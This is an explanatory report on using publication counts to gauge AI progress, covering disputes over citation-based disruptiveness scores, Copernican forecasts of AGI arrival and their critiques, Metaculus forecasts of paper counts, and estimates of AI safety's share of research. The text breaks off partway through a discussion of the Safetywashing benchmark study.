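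Machine learning also does not fit the theory neatly. Neural networks overtook rival methods in the 2010s, while the literature was growing fast, and the transformer, published in 2017, replaced the leading kind of neural network for language within a few years. Evidently, a large field can still replace its dominant methods. Benchmarks may help by letting newcomers show quickly that a method works, which is harder in subjects without agreed tests.

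### The dispute over disruptiveness

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) reached a gloomier conclusion about science as a whole in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They used a citation score called the CD index. Take all the later papers that cite either a given paper or something in its reference list. Let A be the number that cite only the paper, B the number that cite both the paper and its references, and C the number that cite only the references. Then

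CD = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

The score is close to 1 if later researchers cite the paper and stop citing earlier work, which suggests that the paper replaced it. It is close to −1 if they keep citing the earlier work alongside the paper. A paper with A = 12, B = 4 and C = 4 scores 8/20, or 0.4.

Across 45 million papers, the average disruptiveness score five years after publication fell by between 92% and 100% from 1945 to 2010, depending on the field. However, the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed about the same while the total number of papers grew enormously. This suggests that breakthroughs did not become much more frequent as the literature grew.

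In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that missing references seriously distort the scores. If a database has no references for a paper, it can't count later papers that cite them, so B and C are both zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such records were more common among older papers, and most of the original documents did have references that the database had missed. A plotting error had also hidden these records from the charts of the scores.

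A small number of records without references can produce a large decline in the average score. Suppose that these records score 1, that papers with complete records average 0.02, and that the share of records without references falls from 10% to 2%. The overall average then drops from 0.118 to 0.040, a fall of 66%, although the science hasn't changed.

Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that disruptiveness still declines significantly when they leave out the papers without references. Both sides may be partly right, with a decline that is real but much smaller than first reported. A longer reference list also tends to lower a paper's CD index, because later papers are more likely to cite something on it, which raises B and C. Changes in citation habits can therefore look like a decline in originality.

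### Bigger teams and longer reference lists

A blogger looked for signs of a "burden of knowledge", the idea that each generation of researchers must learn more than the last before it can add anything new. If the burden is rising, we would expect researchers to specialise more, work in larger teams and cite more earlier work. Reference lists in AI have indeed grown.

The blogger's search of Semantic Scholar, a free database of papers, returned about 328,000 results from 1980 to 2023. To avoid mixing venues with different practices, the analysis included only 5,186 papers from 12 long-established AI journals and conferences, and 1,422 prominent arXiv papers. Average team size and number of references rose in both groups, and faster in the arXiv group.

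The sample had gaps. For instance, it contained only 48 of the older NeurIPS papers, although the conference accepted 90 in its first year alone. The blogger saw no reason the missing papers would bias the result.

A reader raised a more basic objection, that teams may have grown because graduate students are expected to write more papers than before, and collaborating more is one way to do so. Reference lists could likewise have grown longer because reviewers became stricter or search engines improved. The reader suggested comparing the growth in the number of researchers with the growth in the number of papers, and expected the number of papers to have grown slightly faster.

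Li and colleagues' later figures for arXiv show the reverse: the number of authors in AI categories grew slightly faster than the number of papers. Either papers have become slightly harder to produce, or people have become slightly more generous with authorship. In either case, the change is far too small to support the falls of 8% or 22% a year that result from using the number of papers as a measure of effort. It also doesn't show whether the average paper contains as much new knowledge as it used to.

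### Where better methods come from

Another approach is to ask which ideas made AI systems better, regardless of how many papers were published. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated how much less computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance as methods improve. Using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023, they found that the computing power needed halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of roughly 22,000 times over the whole period.

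A 22,000-fold gain could have come from thousands of papers that each helped a little. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing important innovations from a small language model and measuring how much more computing power it then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain in total. From published results, they estimated that all the others contributed less than another 10-fold. Combined, that is a gain of less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000.

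Most of the missing gain came from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the older neural networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with model size. If the advantage is proportional to C^0.1, where C is training compute, it doubles with each thousandfold increase in compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the transformer would then become 16% more efficient relative to the LSTM every year, with no new research.

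Including this effect, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold gain, leaving a factor of about three unexplained. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounted for most of the gain they explained. The transformer came from one paper by eight authors, out of nearly 700 papers at NeurIPS that year. Its contribution to measured efficiency kept growing for years because companies built larger models.

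This is the best evidence that the pace of progress doesn't always follow the number of papers, but it has limits. The experiments used small models, so the result for large ones is an extrapolation. An innovation may also help more in combination with others than alone. The period studied ends in 2023, which leaves out reasoning models. The analysis also doesn't cover later training stages such as reinforcement learning, which may have produced much of the recent speed-up.

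### The case for a large literature

Even on these figures, the smaller innovations were valuable. A tenfold gain in efficiency equals about a year and a half of growth in computing power at 4.5 times a year, and it costs far less than ten times as many computers. Small gains also multiply, so twenty improvements of 10% each make a system 6.7 times as efficient, even though a reader might reasonably call any one of the twenty papers minor.

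The transformer combined an attention mechanism that other researchers had developed for translation with residual connections from computer vision and layer normalisation, all of which had appeared in separate papers during the previous three years. Crediting the whole gain to the transformer paper makes the earlier ones look useless. Nobody could have known in advance which of the thousands of papers from those years it would build on.

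More papers may also mean more chances of a breakthrough. If one conference paper in 50,000 were as important as the transformer, the 2,701 papers in 2019 would have had a 5% chance of including one, and the 12,249 in 2025 a 22% chance. This assumes that the odds per paper stay the same as the literature grows, but they could easily fall if the additional papers are more routine. Park and colleagues found a stable number of highly disruptive papers, which would suggest that the odds do fall.

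Writing papers may help AI progress most by training researchers, rather than through what the papers contain. Doctoral students learn to do research by writing papers, and many then join the companies that build leading models. Writing a workshop paper that is soon forgotten can still train someone who later improves a system used by millions of people. This effect would take five or ten years to appear, so comparing the number of papers with capabilities in the same year would miss it.

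Papers also spread methods to other fields. A radiologist who reads about a new way to segment images can use it even if the most capable models have not improved. The resulting improvement in her work may be the kind of progress that matters to her patients, but neither the ECI nor METR's time horizon would measure it.

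## Can paper counts forecast when advanced AI will arrive?

Some people have used the growth of the literature to estimate when AI will match the full range of human abilities. They assume only that we are at a typical point in the history of AI research, which lets them calculate a date without knowing how much each paper adds to capabilities. But the date depends heavily on what they count, and a more careful version of the method gives much lower probabilities.

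### The Copernican argument

The Copernican principle is the assumption that an observer's position is ordinary unless there is evidence otherwise. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied it to time when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969. The Wall was then eight years old, and he assumed that his visit fell at a random moment in its life, which gave a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half. If a quarter of the Wall's life had passed, it would last another three times its current age, and if three-quarters had passed, another third of its current age. In Gott's account, quoted in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

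To get the general rule, let T be the total length of something and x the fraction already past, with every value of x from 0 to 1 equally likely. The past is xT and the future is (1 − x)T. The future is more than k times as long as the past whenever x is less than 1/(1 + k), so

P(future > k × past) = 1/(1 + k)

The rule gives a 1/2 chance that at least as much is still to come as has already come, and a 1/20 chance that at least 19 times as much is. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that the rule can apply to quantities other than time that build up, such as the number of people who have bought an album. For research, it would mean there is a 1/(1 + k) probability that the work still needed for advanced AI exceeds k times the work done so far.

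A post on the forum LessWrong, *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival* (2015), applied the rule to AI. It first measured the field's age in calendar time. If AI research began in 1950, it was 65 years old, and the rule gave a 50% chance of strong AI by 2080 and a 95% chance within about 1,300 years.

The post then measured progress in research instead of years. Its writer took growth figures from Microsoft Academic Search, an older catalogue of publications, rather than counting papers. AI publications had at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995, then grown by about 50% every five years until 2010. From this the writer inferred a doubling time of five to ten years, and chose five because of the recent boom in neural networks. The post concluded that there was a 50% chance of strong AI by 2020 and a 95% chance within 15 to 20 years,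 so it would almost certainly arrive before 2035.

### From papers to years

Suppose the cumulative number of papers doubles every D years. After t years there are 2^(t/D) times as many papers as today, so the new papers amount to 2^(t/D) − 1 times the existing ones. Using that as k gives

P(no advanced AI after t years) = 2^(−t/D)

The probability that advanced AI has not yet arrived halves each time the literature doubles, so the median arrival is one doubling time away. The probability of arrival reaches 95% when 2^(t/D) = 20, where t is the time from now and D is the doubling time. This takes log2(20), or about 4.3, doubling times.

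By this formula, a five-year doubling time puts the 95% point in 2037, slightly later than the post's date. Growth of 50% every five years, the most recent figure the post quoted, means a doubling every 8.5 years, which would have put the median at about 2024 and the 95% point at 2052. Strong AI had not arrived by 2020, but the forecast gave only even odds that it would.

The next table applies the rule from 2026 to several quantities. The results illustrate how sensitive the method is and are not forecasts.

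| Quantity | Doubling time | 50% chance within | 95% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years since 1956 | – | 70 years | 1,330 years |
| AI papers in Stanford HAI's count | 8.2 years | 8 years | 35 years |
| Papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2.75 years | 3 years | 12 years |
| Training compute of leading models | 6 months | 6 months | 26 months |

The doubling times for papers come from annual counts, but the formula uses cumulative counts. The two grow at the same rate only if growth has been steady for a long time. Growth at the conferences sped up in recent years, so their cumulative count doubles more slowly than their annual count, and the figures of 3 and 12 years are somewhat too short.

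With steady growth, the predicted date also never gets closer. If a year passes without advanced AI, the median is still one doubling time away. For example, in a 2018 forum discussion, *Greatest lower bound for AGI*, a participant again assumed a five-year doubling time and gave a 50% chance of AGI after one doubling and 75% after two. The median had moved from 2020 to 2023 in three years. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person.)

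### Is our position random?

The physicist Carlton Caves has argued for years that Gott's rule can't predict anything in the way Gott uses it. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves accepts the rule for something whose age is unknown. About half of all living dogs are in the first half of their lives, so a dog of unknown age has an even chance of living at least as long again, but a dog known to be 14 does not.

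Once the age is known, the prediction depends on what one believed beforehand about how long such things last. Let S(x) be the probability, judged before any research began, that advanced AI would take more than x papers. If n papers have appeared without producing it, the chance that it will take more than (1 + k)n is

S((1 + k)n) / S(n)

This equals 1/(1 + k) for every n and k only if S(x) falls in proportion to 1/x, which means assuming that each doubling of the literature has an even chance of being enough to produce advanced AI. The Copernican forecast follows from that assumption alone, without the idea of a random position.

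In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, picked the six that were over ten years old, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its current age. He offered Gott odds of two to one, although Gott's rule implied an even chance. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

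AI research is like one of those six dogs, because we know roughly how old it is and how many papers it has produced. The moment of observation isn't random either, since people are more likely during a boom to ask when AI will arrive. The LessWrong post acknowledges this and also says that its writer is not an AI researcher, so it is hard to justify treating the writer as a random draw from the field.

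Defenders can reasonably reply that a crude rule is useful when little else is known. *Copernican Reasoning About Intelligent Extraterrestrials* notes that Gott's rule can be read as ordinary Bayesian inference from a standard prior (a starting belief) meant to express ignorance. Caves disputes the usual derivation but agrees that the rule is the best choice for something with no identifiable time scale.

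The other reply doesn't rely on a random observer. Ord starts from Laplace's early nineteenth-century problem of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white. If every mix is equally likely at the start and the first n draws are all white, the median wait for a black ball is another n draws. Treating each paper as a draw with the same unknown chance of completing advanced AI gives the Copernican result. But the same starting assumption gives the first paper a 50% chance of success, which nobody would accept for AI.

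### The other assumptions

Even if the rule is valid, it doesn't specify what to count. Counting years gives a median forecast of 70 years, while counting computing power gives six months. Anyone who had applied the rule to training compute at the start of 2012 would have been 95% sure of advanced AI by early 2014. People have also used the principle to argue that AI won't transform the world soon. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* quotes a critic who reasons that one lifetime is a tiny part of 300,000 years of human existence, so it is unlikely to include an especially important period. He is counting years, but counting AI papers instead makes the present look close to the end of the process.

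The calculation also gives every paper equal weight. One reader of the 2015 post objected that more papers were being published, but on less revolutionary things. If progress grows only with the square root of the number of papers, doubling the progress made so far takes four times as many papers, and every waiting time doubles. For Stanford HAI's count, the median wait becomes 16 years and the 95% point becomes 71 years.

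The later dates in the forecast depend most on continued growth. With steady growth of 8.8% a year, all the papers published so far equal about 12 years of current output. If output stayed at its current level, the median would rise from 8 years to 12, and the 95% point from 35 years to about 225.

Another reader pointed out that the argument concerns when exponential growth in AI research will end, which could happen for several reasons. Researchers might build superhuman AI, but they might also find it impossible, move to more exciting subjects or run out of resources. The reader suggested restating the conclusion as a 95% chance that exponential growth in human AI research will have stopped by 2035. That claim is much weaker, since limits on money and people could be enough to make it true.

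### A more careful version

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Davidson also treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a failed trial, but starts with a more plausible chance of success in the first year. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost, and assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of producing it. Laplace's method gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but only because it gives the first year a 50% chance. Davidson looked at other ambitious technologies and chose 1 in 300 instead. After 64 years of failure, the chance for the next year is then 1 in 364, and the chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 is about 4%.

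Davidson uses growth in the number of papers as a substitute for growth in the number of AI researchers, for which he found no direct figures. He needs this growth rate because he redefines a trial as a 1% increase in the total research ever done, measured in researcher-years. The 2019 AI Index shows papers growing by 11.4% a year, while the number of researchers across all American research had grown by 4.3% a year. Faster growth means more trials each year, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 to 8%.

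The Copernican formula gives 82% for the same 16 years and the same 11.4% growth. This tenfold difference comes entirely from the starting belief.

In Davidson's model, the growth rate has a moderate effect on the forecast. Rates in the available sources range from 3% to 21% a year, which give a 3% to 11% chance of AGI by 2036. With growth held at 11%, raising the first-year chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 raises the result from 3% to 16%. A perfect count of AI papers would therefore not resolve the larger uncertainty, which is about the first-year chance.

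Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems can do and meant the 8% estimate as a starting point for people to update. It predates ChatGPT, so it isn't current.

### Forecasting the literature itself

Predicting how many papers will appear is less ambitious than predicting when advanced AI will arrive, and anyone can check the result. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, participants give a probability for each possible count, and the site combines their answers. Each question needs a rule for determining the outcome. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's questions used data from CSET and counted arXiv papers with at least one of five category labels (artificial intelligence, vision, language, machine learning or robotics). The Metaculus questions on subfields relied on searches of arXiv for particular phrases, so a change in researchers' vocabulary could alter the outcome.

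The table compares final median forecasts on Metaculus with the results. The language figures come from Metaculus (2021), the figures for all AI from Metaculus (2019), and the rest from BellardiaLemonus's *AI Safety ∩ AI/DL Research*.

| arXiv papers on | Period | Forecast | Result | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 2019 | 27,400 | 27,050 | 1% |
| Language | year to January 2022 | 9,585 | 8,066 | 19% |
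| Reinforcement learning | year to January 2022 | 4,000 | 3,400 | 18% |
| Few-shot learning (from a handful of examples) | year to January 2022 | 1,800 | 1,700 | 6% |
| Safety, interpretability or explainability | year to January 2022 | 583 | 560 | 4% |

Every forecast was too high, but four of them cover the same year, so a single slow year could explain most of the pattern. The forecast for 2019 was also easier to make, because the question opened in August and closed at the end of October, when most of the year's papers were already public.

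The RAND questions show how much a question's closing date matters. For July to September 2020, the average forecast was 10,793 papers and the actual count was 10,808, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020) kept that question open until 1 October, the day after the period ended. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021) closed its question about the second half of 2021 on the first day of the period, and the crowd did far worse. It gave a 63% chance to more than 30,000 papers and only 1% to fewer than 26,000, but the actual count was below 26,000. At the pace of the third quarter of 2020, half a year would have produced about 21,600 papers, so most of the probability was on growth of at least 39% over that pace.

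Over longer periods, forecasters have revised their estimates upwards. In BellardiaLemonus's essay, the median forecast for the number of few-shot learning papers published from 2020 to the end of 2026 was 13,000. The median on Metaculus was later 19,200, with a 47% chance of more than 20,000, the highest number the question allowed.

A correct forecast of paper counts would show that forecasters understood the recent trend, researchers' posting habits and the rule for settling the question. Conference organisers could use such forecasts to plan how many reviewers they need. But the forecasts are a poor guide to AI capabilities, as a forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 suggests. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had been settled by June 2023. Forecasters had overestimated the number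 of papers and underestimated progress on benchmarks, so anyone who took the lower-than-expected paper counts as a sign of slow progress would have been wrong.

Prieto adds that paper counts over about six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on underlying growth, and that most of the questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release. Forecasters might do better now. But someone who knew that the literature would double by 2034 still couldn't tell whether AGI was a few papers away or would take a hundred times as many papers as exist today.

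## How much of the literature is about safety, and what does that share show?

Published estimates of safety's share of AI research range from about 2% to more than 12%. Safety research, broadly, is work on making AI systems do what people intend and on preventing the harm they could cause. Analysts define it differently and examine different years and parts of the literature. The main counts all show that safety papers have multiplied, with a sharp rise from about 2023. But safety's share of papers is only loosely related to how much effort goes into making AI safe.

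### The two main counts

The broadest count comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which draws on a merged set of bibliographic databases. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. The yearly number roughly quadrupled, growing by 312%.

ETO has since moved the period forward to 2019–2024 (*Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*). ETO's new data include 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.8 million articles, so safety's share is now about 3%.

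The rise from 2% to 3% may not be real. American authors had 30% of the 45,000 articles in the older data, or about 13,500. The newer data replaced 2018 with 2024, which should have raised that number because American output was growing, but it fell to 11,829. ETO had improved its records of authors' affiliations between the two versions, and other changes to the database could also have affected the totals.

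The other main count covers only the leading conferences. In 2026, researchers used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. The model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety papers.

| Year | Safety papers | Other papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
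| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

The three conferences have had similar safety shares. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers in 2026 as it did in 2025, and 8.3% of them are about safety, the three conferences will have accepted about 1,440 safety papers in 2026, nearly twice the 2025 total.

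The share has risen 25-fold since 2019, but the 2019 share is based on only nine papers. With so small a count, chance variation could plausibly put the underlying rise anywhere from 13-fold to 55-fold. Classification errors also matter more in the early years. If the language model wrongly labelled one in 500 of the other papers as safety papers, about five of the nine safety papers from 2019 would be mistakes, but only 22 of the 999 from 2026. The rise from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026 is much more reliable.

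### What counts as safety

Safety research has no leading journal and no arXiv category of its own, so ETO had to write a definition. The definition covers research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs are unusual or hostile), explainability, unwanted bias, and alignment with human values and intentions. It leaves out most work on privacy, as well as research that uses AI to solve other safety problems, such as preventing crime. ETO's staff labelled articles by this definition and then built a classifier, which sometimes includes irrelevant articles.

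ETO deliberately chose a broad definition of AI safety. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that the term has recently expanded beyond existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) to include problems such as bias. Some people in the field have criticised the change and others have welcomed it.

The conference study defines safety more narrowly. Its safety class covers risks from the most advanced systems and from misalignment, which is when a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Truthfulness, reliability and explainability form one separate class, and ethics and fairness form another. A paper on explaining why a bank's model refused a loan would therefore count as safety research for ETO but probably not in the conference study. A paper on regulating advanced AI might count only in the conference study, because that study has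 a category for policy and governance and ETO's definition makes policy research less likely to qualify.

Counting older work on robustness as safety research can change the trend as well as the total. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched CSET's citation clusters for safety research and found eight relevant clusters, with 15,197 papers in total. The largest has 4,406 papers, almost all about adversarial examples. These are inputs designed to make a model fail, such as a stop sign with a few small stickers that a vision system mistakes for a speed limit sign. Research on adversarial examples began growing rapidly around 2017.

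Yet the conference study found only nine safety papers of any kind in 2019. Its language model probably labeled most papers about fooling image classifiers as reliability research, and later papers about tricking chatbots into giving dangerous answers as safety research. If so, part of the rise in the safety share comes from researchers who were already studying attacks and switched from image classifiers to chatbots.

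The highest share, about 12%, comes from a study of generative AI alone. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers from five large AI companies and six American universities and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. Their definition covers problems before and after a system's release. Their collection would exclude a paper that uses an ordinary statistical model to study crop yields, whereas such a paper can lower ETO's safety share.

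| Count | Papers examined | Definition of safety | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2018–2023 | AI research with English titles and abstracts | Broad, including bias and explainability | 45,000 | 2% |
| ETO, 2019–2024 | AI research in English | The same | about 56,000 | about 3% |
| Conference study, 2019–2026 | Papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Advanced systems and misalignment | 2,328 | 4.2% |
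| Strauss and colleagues, 2020 to March 2025 | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions | Safety and reliability, before and after release | 1,178 | 12.5% |

### Comparing the same years

The conference study uses a narrower definition of safety than ETO but has a higher share, mostly because the two figures cover different years. The conferences' 8.3% is for 2026 alone, which ETO's data don't reach. From 2019 to 2024, the three conferences accepted 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%, compared with about 3% in ETO's data for the same years.

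An average over six years can also hide a rising share. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gave a share of 2% for 2017–2022, and the next edition gave the same figure for 2018–2023, even though the yearly number of safety articles quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. If AI research as a whole doubled over those years, safety's share also doubled, from about 1.3% to 2.6%, averaging 2%.

The surge came at a similar time in both sources. ETO found an especially large jump in 2023, and the biggest jump at the conferences came in 2024, when the share rose from 1.5% to 4.2%. The same wave of research could explain both jumps, since conference papers lag behind preprints. That wave followed the release of ChatGPT, which gave researchers a widely used system to test and attack.

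ETO's data also show large differences between countries. The third column of the next table gives safety articles as a share of each country's AI articles.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of the country's AI research | Growth in safety | Growth in all AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| China | 6,772 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
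| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| India | 2,327 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all five countries. The United States has the highest share of safety research but the slowest growth, so the other countries are catching up. The Chinese figures need particular care because, according to ETO's *Documentation*, the data omit articles without an English title or abstract, and nobody can tell from the remaining articles whether safety is more or less common among the missing ones.

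### Which topics dominate

The conference study gave each safety paper one of 17 topics. The four largest account for 73% of the papers.

| Topic | What it covers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to follow human intentions and values | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Making models resist hostile inputs | 298 |
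| Red-teaming | Attacking a system to find its weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Protections against harmful use or behaviour | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on work that people struggle to check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could help cause serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watching a system for signs of trouble | 53 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that hide their aims or mislead people | 34 |
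| Control | Limiting the harm from a model that may be working against its developers | 9 |
| Model organisms | Building models with a known fault in order to study it | 5 |
| Biorisk | AI's contribution to biological threats | 3 |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 2 |

The remaining 106 papers cover multi-agent safety, agent foundations, policy, and strategy and forecasting. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

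Safety papers from the leading companies show a similar concentration. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving training from human feedback was the subject of 31 papers, and interpretability of 19. One paper was about model organisms, and none were about control or the safety of interactions between AI systems.

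People may be working on a topic even if its count is low. The conference study gives each paper only one label, so a paper on monitoring an untrustworthy model may be counted under monitoring instead of control. Forecasting and strategy are also unusual subjects for a machine-learning conference. Researchers may deliberately leave other work unpublished. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on how a company prevents misuse could help people get around its defences.

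Strauss and colleagues were more worried about what happens after a system is released. They searched titles and abstracts for terms related to medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and other high-risk subjects. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. When they divided credit for each paper among its authors, the companies had eight papers on misinformation and the universities had 53.

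These percentages are probably too low. The medical search used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper about a chatbot that gives patients a wrong diagnosis unless the abstract contained one of them. But such omissions affect companies and universities alike, so they don't easily explain the difference between the two on misinformation.

### Who writes safety papers

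Most safety papers at the conferences now come from people without a known tie to a safety organisation. The conference study searched the papers for names from a list of such organisations, training programmes and funders, including the large AI companies, and had a language model check each match. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text (16%) had a tie, compared with five of nine in 2019.

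Five out of nine is too small a sample for a useful comparison. Across all years, about 600 of the study's roughly 2,300 papers had ties, so about a third of the papers before 2026 must have had them. Missing data can't easily explain the fall from a third to 16%. The team estimates that its method misses about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%.

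An organisation's paper count depends heavily on the attribution rule. If each paper is credited only to the organisation that led it, MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, ranks first with 48 papers, and Google DeepMind has 42. If a paper counts for every organisation with an affiliated author, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Open Philanthropy is acknowledged as a funder in 120 papers, and no other philanthropic funder is acknowledged in more than ten.

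Staff numbers also suggest that most of the growth came from outside the full-time safety workforce. An estimate from 2022 put about 300 full-time workers in technical safety research and 100 in related work such as policy and advocacy. The same analyst's estimates for 2025 were about 600 in technical research and 500 in related work. Technical staff roughly doubled in three years, while safety papers at the conferences rose more than 15-fold, from 48 to 744.

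Safety staff are unlikely to have become nearly eight times as productive. If the 744 papers had as many authors as the average computer science paper on arXiv, they list about 3,500 authors, counting people once for each paper they worked on. Many of these must be academics who don't work for a safety organisation. The staff estimate leaves these academics out, and one of its readers objected to that.

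The staff list also has errors. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The list includes 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, although someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Even a perfect list would measure the size of safety organisations rather than the number of people doing safety research.

The growth outside these organisations could mean that safety has become a normal subject for machine-learning researchers, or that more researchers now describe ordinary work on language models in safety terms. The conference study can't distinguish between these explanations, because its classifier used only titles and abstracts. The team recommends improving the quality and relevance of research by people already interested in safety, not just increasing the number of papers.

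### A rising share and a widening gap

Safety's share of papers accepted at the conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 6.1% in 2025, but safety papers fell further behind in absolute numbers. The conferences accepted 2,683 more non-safety papers than safety papers in 2019 and 10,761 more in 2025.

From 2024 to 2025, the conferences added 3,344 papers, of which 374, or 11%, were about safety. Safety's share of all papers rose from 4.2% as a result. But the gap between the number of safety papers and the number of other papers still widened, as it does whenever safety papers make up less than half of the additional papers.

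The share of papers about safety describes how the field divides its attention, but the number of safety papers is more relevant to whether researchers are making progress on a particular problem, since one good method can protect many systems. The gap between safety papers and the rest of the literature would matter most if every new technique needed its own safety research, which nobody has shown.

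In ETO's data for 2018–2023, safety research made up 2% of AI articles but received about 3.5% of the citations, because the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16. These shares are still a poor measure of the effort that goes into safety research, because a short theoretical note and a year of experiments each count as one article.

### Safety at AI companies

Companies devote more of their published research to safety than universities do, at least in generative AI. Strauss and colleagues put the share at 16% for companies and 12% for universities, again dividing credit among authors. ETO's broader data cover more companies, and dividing each company's safety articles by all its AI articles gives 9% for IBM, 8% for Amazon, 7% for Microsoft and Meta, 5% for Tencent and 3% for Alibaba.

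Companies are even more prominent in citations. In the data that Strauss and colleagues collected, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. A few famous papers can greatly change such totals. The data recorded zero citations for OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000, while all of OpenAI's other generative AI papers together had 17,709.

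In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke tried to track the share of safety research at individual companies. He had a language model judge by title whether each of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers was about safety. The share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but fell at Anthropic, which has a reputation for putting safety first.

Anthropic's safety share may have fallen because Finke hadn't included a separate alignment site, which a reader pointed out is the only place many of the company's safety posts appear. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work on subjects such as biology, which lowers its safety share without reducing the amount of safety work it does. The samples were also small, and the 90% confidence intervals for the companies overlapped or nearly did.

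Another reader had a more serious objection, that companies publish little of their research on making leading language models more capable. The safety share of their published work can therefore rise just because they keep more of that research secret. Suppose a company has 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects. If it publishes everything, its safety share is 20%. If it then keeps 60 capability projects secret, the share rises to 50%, even though nobody has moved to safety work.

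### Safety work outside the conferences

Safety researchers publish much of their work as preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, which the conference study leaves out. ETO's count covers preprints but misses work that exists only on a website. Strauss and colleagues had to collect Anthropic's research from the company's site because OpenAlex contained none of its papers.

The conference share could therefore rise because safety researchers have started submitting work they used to post online. If they produce 1,000 pieces of research a year and the fraction published at the conferences grows from 5% to 10%, their conference papers double from 50 to 100. This probably explains only some of the recent rise, since most of the new papers come from people outside the safety organisations.

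### Research that serves both safety and capability

Some research makes AI systems both safer and more useful, and it is unclear how to count it. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. Delaney and colleagues write that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research. Among the company papers they found, the largest category was work on improving human feedback.

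Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score per model. This single score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. Without ties, its formula is

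ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

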